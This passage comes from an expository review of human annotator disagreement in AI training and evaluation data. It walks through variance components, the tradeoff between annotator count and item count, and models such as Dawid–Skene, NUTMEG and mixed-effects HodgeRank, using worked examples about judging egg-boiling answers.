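Chew and colleagues use the last model as a diagnostic test. If annotators share one truth, they should disagree mainly because some items confuse everybody, so variance between items should be much larger than all other variance. If each annotator has their own truth, variance between labelers and between labeler–judge pairs should be much larger than variance between items. Variance between pairs means that some people consistently accept each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict. They conclude that individual truths describe the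 task better, and suggest training on the distribution of labels instead of the consensus.

Their figures don't support that conclusion very well. The variance between items (0.94) is four times the variance between pairs (0.23), and labelers account for almost nothing (0.02). Their test for individual truths requires the opposite pattern. The largest component, 1.16, is variance between judges, some of whom accept more explanations than others. This is level noise, which can occur even when there is only one right answer. Adding the fixed residual of 3.29 gives a total of 5.64, of which judges make up about 21%, items 17% and pairs 4%. Even the 4% is hard to interpret, because in four of the 16 pairs people judge their own explanations, and they may be more lenient with those.

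The variance of 1.41 measures how much annotators differ in how often they reject their own labels. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of them, and some rejected many more. An annotator who often changes their mind is inconsistent, which doesn't show that they hold a stable view others don't share, so the variance is not strong evidence of such views.

Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of annotators departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones, while the odds of their rejecting their own labels were only 0.68 times as high. They infer that people find their own reading of an ambiguous item coherent even when others disagree. This may be true, but both results follow partly from how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it. Annotators have little room to depart from the consensus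 on an item with only one acceptable label, and those who reject their own label remove a vote that could have made the item ambiguous.

The "trials" in Chew and colleagues' data are two scorings of the same label, one by whether it matched the consensus and one by a rule that also took the explanation into account. The variance of 0.05 between them therefore doesn't measure occasion noise. Four annotators are also very few for estimating differences between people. Even if we knew exactly how strict each annotator was, the true variance in the population they came from could plausibly be less than half the estimate or more than ten times the estimate.

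Chew and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the diagnostic as evidence toward human label variation, not proof of it, since two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying on overlapping words, or because they had the same training. The data show a mixture of hard items, strict and lenient judges, and a small amount of alignment between particular people. None of the three models estimates δ_ij, the stable response of one person to one item, which would reveal individual truths most directly. It remains in the residual with occasion noise.

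### Physicians judging medical answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses judgments from far more people. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for AI systems' answers to health questions, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response to a conversation met a particular criterion. The 34 criteria include asking for missing context and referring emergencies. A case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion, and most of the 29,511 cases went to two physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

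The mixed model had one effect for the physician and one for the criterion, with labels coded 1 for met and 0 for not met.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

Physicians differed little in overall leniency. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They treat the physician share of variance as level noise and the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case.

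This reading makes disagreement look larger than it is, because the model has no term for the individual case. Suppose one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. Two physicians who agree about both will each give the first a 1 and the second a 0. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains this variation, so the model counts it as residual. The 81.8% therefore includes differences between cases on which physicians agree.

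The published figures allow a rough correction, which Borgohain and Mariathas do not make. Two labels for the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. Physicians disagreed in about 22% of pairs, so the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, which leaves 0.07 for differences between cases.

| Part of the variance | Size | Share of total |
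|---|---|---|
| Within cases, where physicians disagree | 0.11 | About 61% |
| Between cases, where physicians agree | 0.07 | About 39% |

The criteria account for at most 0.03 of the 0.07. The other 0.04 or more must come from the residual, so over a quarter of what Borgohain and Mariathas call pattern and occasion noise is agreement. Subtracting the small physician share leaves pattern and occasion noise with at most about 59% of the variance. That is still the largest part, but the data contain more consensus than the 81.8% figure suggests.

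No physician judged the same case twice, so the remaining variance within cases can't be divided into pattern noise and occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas think occasion noise could plausibly make up 20% to 40% of their residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Reading a biopsy is a different task from judging a chatbot's answer, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

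The HealthBench data contain one sign of persistent disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas added an interaction between physician and criterion to their model, it accounted for about half of the variance previously assigned to the criteria. That would be roughly 8% of the total, three times the share for general leniency. Physicians apparently apply particular criteria in their own consistent ways, which can be measured without repeating a case because the same criteria come up in many cases.

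### Missing information and medical ambiguity

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried, with little success, to predict which cases would divide physicians. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. Disagreement varied little between medical specialties, and none of the 300 possible pairs showed a significant gap. A classifier that used embeddings of the full text did no better than guessing.

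The most useful predictor came from tags that a separate group of physicians had attached to the conversations. The tags distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove, such as uncertainty caused by a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase, from medical ambiguity that would remain.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Baseline |
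| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as with no uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians who know a question is unsettled can still agree that a good answer should say so. When the conversation leaves out whether the patient is pregnant, each physician has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones. The egg prompt that didn't say "soft-boiled" had the same problem.

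This suggests that developers can reduce some disagreement by writing fuller prompts, but the effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The comparison also does not hold the criterion constant. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context, and physicians may have applied these criteria more often to conversations that lacked context. Adding the missing details to some of the conversations and asking new physicians to judge both versions would properly test whether fuller prompts reduce disagreement.

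### When the task format changes

A mixed model can include any condition that researchers vary, such as how they ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, re-annotated part of a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic to see whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the format. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 conversations, each with two possible responses. In one format, annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. The same two people judged each conversation in both formats, at different times and in a new order.

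Agreement was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa (which penalizes large differences more) of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. This result doesn't support the belief that people find comparisons easier and more reliable than ratings, which is often why developers collect preferences.

However, people disagreed about different items in each format. The amount of disagreement over a conversation in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived each person's preferences from their ratings. These matched the preferences the same person had stated directly 60% of the time, while two different people's stated preferences matched 59% of the time. The gap is larger when measured by kappa, 0.50 against 0.40, but one person's answers in two formats still differed nearly as much as two people's answers in the same format.

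Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The first claim is difficult to establish with two annotators per item, since two people will often agree about a contentious item by chance. Suppose that pairs of annotators disagree 10% of the time on half of the items and 40% of the time on the other half. If disagreement is otherwise random, disagreement in one round will correlate at only 0.12 with disagreement in another, despite the fourfold difference between the two halves.

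The lack of repeats also weakens the second claim. Persistent disagreement between the same two people should have reappeared in the other format, and mostly it did not. The format may have changed what they were judging, or they may have answered differently because it was another day. To tell these explanations apart, some of the students would have had to do the same format twice. The study also provides little evidence about differences between human annotators, because its "choice of annotators" is between people and language models. The models disagreed about different items than the people did, but the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

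### How many people to ask

Variance components help a developer decide how many annotators to hire. If k people judge each case and the developer averages their judgments, disagreement within the case shrinks in proportion to k while the real differences between cases stay the same. The reliability of the average is:

reliability = V_between / (V_between + V_within / k)

This is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k people judging the same cases. With the rough HealthBench figures of 0.07 between cases and 0.11 within them, it grows as follows:

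| Annotators per case | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

For one annotator, this is the same as agreement corrected for chance. Physicians disagreed in about 22% of pairs, while labels from two random cases would differ about 36% of the time, so the corrected agreement is 1 − 0.22/0.36 = 0.39. HealthBench usually has two physicians per case, and a second pair would reproduce the first pair's average rather poorly. Going from two physicians to ten raises reliability by 0.30, and adding another ten raises it by only 0.06.

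Using different people matters because averaging repeated answers from the same person reduces only occasion noise. Asking two people five times each costs as much as asking ten people once, but if the two share an unusual view, their average will retain it however often they answer.

A panel's ratings can be highly reliable without capturing the range of opinion. If one person in ten holds a certain view, a panel of five will miss it 59% of the time, and a panel of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Estimating how common a view is takes even more people. If 30% of the population would reject an answer, the share who reject it in a panel of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A developer who wants soft labels therefore needs larger panels than one who wants only an average or a majority vote.

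### Splitting a fixed budget

Most developers can pay for a limited number of judgments, so asking more people about each prompt means using fewer prompts. Suppose a developer wants one number for a whole test set, such as the share of a system's answers that people accept. With N prompts and K annotators for each, and no annotator judging more than one prompt, the variance of the overall average is:

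V_between / N + V_within / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays constant, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. With 1,000 judgments and the HealthBench figures, asking one person about each of 1,000 cases gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while asking ten people about each of 100 cases gives 2.8. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rankings were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents. The study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test panels of ten or more.

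Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach a different answer for developers who care about the spread of opinion. The researchers, at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, note that the custom of collecting three to five labels per item comes from work on training models, not on testing them. They simulated tests in which one system really is better than another and looked for the smallest budget that would reveal it:

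1. Draw a set of label proportions for each item, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw K human labels for the item from those proportions.
3. Draw K outputs from system A, using the same proportions, so that A imitates people perfectly.
4. Draw K outputs from system B after mixing some random noise into the proportions.
5. Score both systems against the human labels, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times to see whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce.

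They ran this for five sets of labels, including judgments of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 annotators per item. For every dataset, at least one scoring method revealed the better system with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten annotators per item. An earlier simulation by the same team, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that it could be worth collecting as many as 100 responses per item, even if that meant having fewer items.

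The best split depended on the score. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more items when the aim is to check a system against the majority vote, and more annotators per item when the aim is to compare it with the full range of opinion. One or two votes are too few to estimate a spread of opinion. In the simulation, though, K is also the number of outputs from each system, so part of the benefit of a large K comes from sampling the systems more often, which needs no annotators.

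The simulation also leaves out the annotator effect. It draws the labels for each item independently, as if every item had different annotators, but real annotators usually judge many items. A strict annotator affects all of those items in the same direction, so adding items does less to cancel this out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real judgments. In one condition they drew annotators separately for each item, and in the other they kept the same people across many items. Two datasets made the second condition possible. In DICES, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and in a collection of social media comments, people had labeled toxicity in batches of 20. The table gives the smallest budget needed to identify the better system when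 a fifth of the worse system's responses were altered at random, followed by the best number of annotators per item.

| Dataset and score | Annotators drawn separately for each item | Same annotators across items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, majority vote | 25,000 labels, 20 per item | Not reached with 50,000 |
| Chatbot safety, label proportions | 1,000 labels, 80 per item | 2,500 labels, 100 per item |
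| Toxicity, majority vote | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 5,000 labels, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, label proportions | 1,000 labels, 8 per item | 2,500 labels, 10 per item |

Keeping track of annotators raised the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.5 to 5 wherever the test succeeded, so 1,000 labels is too few for many real projects. The results also complicate Korn and Welty's advice about majority votes. The best number of annotators per item was 1 for toxicity, 20 for chatbot safety and 100 for a third dataset, on offensiveness. The results for larger panels may be less reliable because the researchers drew annotators with replacement, so a simulated panel of 100 may include the same few people many times.

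In all of these simulations, the ideal system gives each label exactly as often as people do. If 5% of the labels are slips, system A has to make the same slips 5% of the time, and a system that answered as people would on a second look would score worse. A larger panel measures the spread of labels more precisely, but the spread still includes occasion noise.

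## Models that estimate annotator error and group differences together

A developer who wants to keep differences of opinion but remove mistakes has to work out which labels are mistakes. Variance components can't show this because they describe a whole dataset. Latent-variable models are meant to help by using the labels to infer things nobody observes directly, such as an item's correct label or an annotator's reliability. The early models assume one correct label per item and treat every departure from it as error. Some later models allow each group its own correct label, or each person their own ranking.

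### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often each person who fills in a patient's record makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. In the model, every item has a hidden true label, and every annotator has an error table that gives the probability of their choosing each label for each possible true label.

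Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the error tables by counting. Anyone who knew the error tables could calculate the most probable true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to fill in their error table. Count how common each true label is.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item.
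4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the frequency of a true label, p(c), by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if c were true:

P(c is true) ∝ p(c) × e₁(label₁ | c) × e₂(label₂ | c) × …

Multiplying is correct only if annotators err independently, so that knowing one person made a mistake on an item doesn't help predict whether another made the same mistake. This assumption fails when annotators share an unusual view.

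Suppose seven annotators judge 100 answers about cooking eggs. Forty are sensible answers that recommend firm yolks, 30 recommend runny yolks, and 30 are plainly wrong. Five of the annotators like runny yolks but are a little careless. Each slips on ten answers (four firm, three runny and three wrong), and no two slip on the same one. Ben and Eva never slip, but they reject every runny yolk. The majority accepts the 70 firm and runny answers, and step 2 gives these results:

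| Annotator | Accepts "acceptable" answers | Rejects "unacceptable" answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 90% |
| Ben or Eva | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 70% |

The two most careful annotators get the worst scores. Further rounds barely change anything, because the model already assigns each of its answers a probability of more than 99%.

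The low scores also affect new items. Say that another runny-yolk answer goes to only three people. One of the five accepts it, and Ben and Eva reject it. The two possibilities have these weights:

- Acceptable: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.116
- Unacceptable: 0.30 × 0.10 × 1 × 1 = 0.030

The model gives a probability of 0.116 / 0.146, or 79%, that the answer is acceptable, so its result agrees with the one careless annotator and not with the two careful ones.

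The error tables contain a clue, because Ben and Eva err in only one direction, while someone who clicked at random would err in both. But a lazy annotator who rejected a random 43% of the acceptable answers would have the same table as Ben, since the table doesn't record which answers an annotator rejected.

### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a solution that also tests whether there is a single set of right answers. Their approach, cultural consensus theory, makes three assumptions: one answer key applies to everybody, people answer independently, and each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. They call this chance the person's competence, D. Someone who doesn't know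 the answer guesses among the L options. Two people, i and j, then give the same answer with probability

M = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

which rearranges to

D_i D_j = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

The rate at which two people agree gives the product of their competences, so the rates among three people are enough to calculate each person's competence without an answer key. Suppose A, B and C answer true-or-false questions. A and B agree 86% of the time, A and C 72.5%, and B and C 70%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives products of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. A's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, or 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.5.

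With more people, the equations outnumber the unknowns. Forty-one people form 820 pairs but have only 41 competences. If they don't share an answer key, no set of competences will fit all the pairs well. Romney and colleagues check the fit with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain a table of agreements. If there is one key, the first factor is competence. Everyone's score on it should be positive, and the factor should be several times as large as the second.

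| Questions | People | First factor | Second factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge | 41 students in California | 13.95 | 2.71 | 5.1 |
| Which of 27 diseases are contagious | 24 people in Guatemala | 0.69 | 0.08 | 8.6 |
| Which of the same diseases need cold remedies | 23 people in Guatemala | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

(The sizes in the first row are on a different scale, so only the ratios are comparable.)

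The researchers had an answer key for the general-knowledge test. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence estimated from the key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got one wrong because most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and a model that infers truth from agreement can't distinguish a fact from a widely shared mistake.

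The questions about hot and cold remedies failed the test. The second factor was almost as large as the first, and 11 people had negative values on the first. Two groups with different answer keys could produce this pattern, but so could people who share no beliefs on the subject. A large second factor is therefore a reason to look for groups but doesn't by itself show that they exist. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 12 people with positive values, who should have fitted a single key if they formed a group. They didn't (the first two factors were 0.24 and 0.22), and the researchers concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases need which remedies.

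In the egg example, the first factor would be a little over 2.5 times as large as the second. That is well below the ratio for general knowledge, so this test would give some warning of the split that the error tables don't show.

If the theory's assumptions hold, nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. But Romney and colleagues think the assumptions probably fail when the average correlation between people falls much below 0.3, and they say preferences need a different kind of model. So the theory would not suit many subjective labelling tasks. When Röttger and colleagues asked annotators for their personal feelings about hateful posts, kappa was only 0.20. For yes-or-no labels, kappa is roughly comparable to the average correlation between people.

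### A separate truth for each group

If a developer knows which annotators belong to which group, a model can infer one answer key per group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built such a model by extending MACE, an earlier one that infers a single true label per item along with each annotator's reliability. NUTMEG takes as input the labels, the annotator who gave each one, and a group for each annotator, such as an age band. It assumes that labels arise like this:

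1. For each item, each group has its own true label. Two groups may have the same one or different ones.
2. Each time an annotator judges an item, they pay attention with probability θ, which is their competence.
3. If they pay attention, they give their group's true label.
4. Otherwise they pick a label according to a habit of their own, such as usually choosing "polite", and are right only by luck.

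Ivey and colleagues call step 4 spamming, but the term covers any departure from the group's label, deliberate or not. The fitting process finds the truths, competences and habits that best explain the observed labels. If Ben and Eva formed a known group, NUTMEG would estimate high competence for both and a group key that rejects runny yolks.

In NUTMEG's published equations, the groups' true labels are independent of one another and each annotator belongs to one group, so fitting NUTMEG amounts to fitting a single-truth model to each group separately. Estimates for a small group therefore don't use other groups' labels for the same item, even if the groups nearly always agree. The exception is an optional step that estimates a group's label for items it never judged.

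Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on synthetic data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item got five annotations. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often annotators spammed, from 0% to an average of 25%. They compared the model with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other models that infer a single true label for each item.

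All five comparison methods got worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most opinions of both groups, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its competence estimates correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which can rate good annotators as bad when they disagree. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. The overestimates matter for training because a model could learn group differences that don't exist.

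The simulated annotators fit the model's assumptions exactly, with one true answer per group and random spam, so these results are close to the model's best possible performance.

### Small or wrongly defined groups

In the simulation, about a third of the items received no label from the minority group, and many of the rest received only one. When only one member of a group has labeled an item, the only way to tell a minority opinion from a mistake is to look at that person's labels on other items.

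A second simulation measured how many labels small groups need. The two groups disagreed on 20% of the items, so using the majority's opinion to predict the minority's would have been right 80% of the time. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. Ivey and colleagues advise recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more labels from everyone.

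Wrongly defined groups cause a different problem, which the simulations did not test. If the developer groups annotators by gender, and one in five of both the men and the women distrust runny yolks, the cautious annotators are a minority in each group. NUTMEG would then estimate that both men and women accept runny yolks and give the cautious annotators low competence, much as Dawid–Skene does. More data would increase its confidence in these estimates without correcting them.

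Something like this may have happened with real labels. Ivey and colleagues applied NUTMEG to POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings of how offensive or polite texts are, with demographic details for each annotator. They ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, leaving out groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels. They then trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict each group's labels, and compared its predictions with labels from new annotators in that group.

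Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness more accurately than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or all annotators' original labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues found many highly subjective examples in the offensiveness data, such as encouraging remarks with vulgar words, and concluded that opinions on these did not vary systematically by group. People may well have stable views about swearing that their age and gender don't predict.

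In the politeness experiment, the classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels had a separate output for each group, while those trained on majority votes and MACE's labels had one output for everybody. Ivey and colleagues did not try a majority vote within each group, so the improvement may come from separating the groups rather than from estimating annotators' competence.

### Grouping annotators by how they label

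Many datasets have no demographic details about their annotators, and those that do may not have the relevant ones. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators by their labels alone. They compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both have judged, and use 1 − κ as the distance between them. For emotions, where an item can have several labels, they measure the overlap between the two annotators' sets of labels. They then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the annotators into as many clusters as the smallest number of labels on any item. The majority vote within each cluster is treated as the label of a single annotator.

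The experiments covered 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Only 15 datasets needed clustering, because in the other 25 every annotator had judged every item and each annotator counted as a cluster. On the 15, Belay and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the overall majority vote, on individual annotators and on clusters. For the last two, they tried three designs: separate models, a single model with a yes-or-no output per annotator or cluster, and a single model that treats each annotator or cluster as a separate task. The final label came from a vote over the predictions for the annotators or clusters.

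The scores below are macro-F1 averages over the 15 datasets. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare and common labels equal weight.

| Design | One per annotator | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| One model, yes-or-no outputs | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| One model, separate tasks | 57.2 | 64.1 |

Training on the majority vote gave an average score of 52.7. The averages are approximate because a few scores differ between the paper's tables. For example, the majority-vote score for sentiment in Yoruba is 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another.

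The gains from clustering are uneven. With separate tasks, clusters beat individual annotators by 6.9 points on average, but by only about 1.5 points if we leave out three of the sentiment datasets. On two of those three, the weak comparison scores seem to result from failed training. In Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of the posts are neutral, so a model that labelled everything "neutral" would score 26.5, the majority-vote model's exact score. In Nigerian Pidgin, labelling everything "negative" would score about 23.7, and the majority-vote model scored 23.5. These models apparently learned only to predict the most common label, so their low scores are weak evidence that majority votes are bad training data.

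Belay and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the uneven workload. Of the 11 annotators in the Nigerian Pidgin data, one labelled 46% of the posts and another labelled 4%, which is very little to train a model on. Clustering pools such small contributions and reduces the number of models to train. Neither benefit requires the clusters to reflect shared opinions. The scoring doesn't test whether they do, because it compares the final predictions with the overall majority vote. A cluster with a coherent minority view would lower the score whenever its vote changed the result.

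### Careless clusters

A cluster might consist of people who share an outlook or of people who weren't paying attention, and the study includes no check for the second kind. K-means could easily group people who click at random, even though they don't agree with one another. The algorithm works on coordinates, and the obvious coordinates for an annotator are their distances to everyone else. Random clickers all have a distance of about 1 to everybody, so their coordinates are nearly identical.

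Careless annotators can also agree perfectly. In *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016), Xu, Xiong and colleagues asked people on the internet to choose the better of two images. Of the ten annotators with the strongest habit of clicking one side, seven had clicked left every time, up to 96 times in a row. The researchers traced this to the website's default setting, which selected the left button. Annotators who saw the same images on the same sides and always clicked left would have given identical answers. If those annotators made up a group, NUTMEG would treat their answers as the truth.

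A developer could separate these cases with a few additional questions.

| Members of the cluster | Agree with one another beyond chance | Repeat their answers when asked again | Keep their choice when the options swap places | Answer undisputed items correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click at random | No | No | No | No |
| Always click left | Only if they saw the same order | Yes, if the order stays the same | No | No |
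| Misread the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Share a view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ben and Eva would pass all four tests. They agree with each other, they would reject runny yolks again tomorrow, and they judged the other 70 answers correctly. Asking the same question twice is especially informative for annotators like them. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna people in Peru to identify manioc plants and later asked them again. Those who agreed most with other people also agreed most with their own earlier answers, as expected if agreement reflects knowledge. An annotator with a considered minority view would be an exception, agreeing closely with their own earlier answers but poorly with everyone else's.

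The third row is the difficult case because the tests detect a shared misreading only if the undisputed items happen to expose it. Distinguishing a shared misreading from a shared view requires asking annotators for their reasons.

### Personal rankings and position bias

Preferences between two options give a model more to work with, because each option can appear in many pairs and on either side of the screen. HodgeRank, an older method, finds the one set of scores that best fits everyone's choices. It leaves the rest as conflict, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Xiong and colleagues divide that remainder into personal preferences, position bias and noise. When annotator u sees option i on the left and option j on the right, the model is:

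y = (θ_i + δ_i) − (θ_j + δ_j) + γ + ε

A positive y means the annotator chooses the left option. Here θ is an option's common score, δ is the annotator's personal deviation from it, γ is the annotator's bias toward the left side, and ε is random noise. This is another mixed model, but it estimates each annotator's deviations as well as the common scores.

Say that Ben compares two answers. The common scores are 0.6 for boiling an egg for six minutes and 0.2 for ten minutes. His personal deviations are −0.5 and +0.3, so his own scores are 0.1 and 0.5, and he prefers ten minutes by 0.4. He also has a position bias of 0.5. Without noise, he would respond as follows:

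| On the left | On the right | Preference for the left answer | Bias | y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | Ten minutes | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 | Six minutes |
| Ten minutes | Six minutes | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | Ten minutes |

Ben picks the left answer both times, but swapping the answers reverses the sign of his preference and leaves his bias unchanged. The average of the two values of y is therefore his bias, 0.5, and half the difference between them is his preference, 0.4. In practice the data include only which answer he picks, so the model needs many comparisons. These can use different pairs, because his distrust of short boiling times would affect his choices whenever a six-minute answer appears. With enough comparisons, the model can estimate the stable personal differences that remained mixed with occasion noise in the physicians' judgments.

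The number of personal scores grows with every annotator, so the model could easily fit noise. Xu, Xiong and colleagues assume that most annotators follow the common ranking and have no bias. Their algorithm starts with everyone at the common ranking and gradually lets individuals depart from it, beginning with those whose large deviations are supported by many comparisons. It stops when it best predicts held-out choices.

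They compared this with plain HodgeRank by training on 70% of the comparisons and predicting the other 30%. The errors appear to be mean squared errors. If so, predicting a tie every time would give an error of 1 on the three real datasets.

| Comparisons | Annotators | HodgeRank error | Mixed-effects error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 500 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Which of two faces is older | 94 | 0.572 | 0.446 |
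| Which of two images has better quality | 342 | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Which of two universities is more attractive | 340 | 0.822 | 0.720 |

The image-quality errors are for one of the 15 sets of images, while the 342 annotators are the total across all 15. That task had the largest improvement, but much of it may come from modelling careless clicks. Nine of the first ten annotators the algorithm singled out for their personal rankings had always clicked the same side. Their choices contained no information about the images, so the model estimated nearly equal personal scores for all the images, far from the common ranking. The equation is meant to capture carelessness in γ, but some of it ended up in δ too. A version with position bias and no personal rankings would have shown how much each part contributed, but the researchers do not report one.

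The comparisons of faces show that a real deviation from the common ranking can be right or wrong. The common ranking wrongly placed a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old. One annotator who deviated far from it ordered this pair correctly. Another ranked most of the faces in nearly the reverse order, which the researchers took for sabotage. A developer could not use the size of δ to decide which of the two annotators to keep, but in this case could check their answers against the real ages.

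The model also misses distinct preferences in people who make few comparisons. For the universities, it found distinct personal rankings for only seven of the 340 annotators. Xu, Xiong and colleagues note that others had large deviations too, but had made too few comparisons for the algorithm to detect them. Annotators made an average of about 26 comparisons each, for a list of 261 universities.

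## What written explanations show about the reasoning behind disagreement

Annotators' reasons can help distinguish a shared view from a shared misreading. Researchers have studied these reasons most closely in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, annotators accept a premise as true and label a hypothesis "entailment" if it follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the question open.

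### One sentence pair, eight annotators

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a premise-hypothesis pair that eight people labeled and explained. In the premise, an author started with hunches about what can go wrong in managing agencies and about what would count as evidence for or against those hunches. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic.

| Annotator | Label | Reason, in short |
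|---|---|---|
| A, E, F, G | Neutral | The text doesn't show whether the hunches were realistic |
| B | Contradiction | People who write about a subject usually know enough to have sensible hunches |
| C | Contradiction | The author gave evidence for the hunches |
| D | Contradiction | The text doesn't say the hunches were unrealistic |
| H | Contradiction | The author offers possible evidence, so the hunches could be realistic |

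The labels split four to four, but the reasons don't fall into two matching groups. B really does draw conclusions from the text differently, relying on general knowledge about authors that the neutral group leaves out. C seems to have misread the premise, which mentions what would count as evidence but doesn't provide any. D gives nearly the same reason as the neutral group and seems to use "contradiction" for anything the text doesn't support. H's reason, that the hunches could be realistic, fits "neutral" better than the label H chose. Perhaps only one of the four "contradiction" labels reflects a different view of the sentence pair.

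### Whether a split recurs among other people

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits are more than scattered errors. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets to 50 online workers, who rated the hypothesis on a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). They dropped 14 workers whose answers correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each. Including these workers did not change the overall conclusions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also rescaled each worker's answers so that someone who kept to the middle of the slider would not appear to disagree with everyone else.

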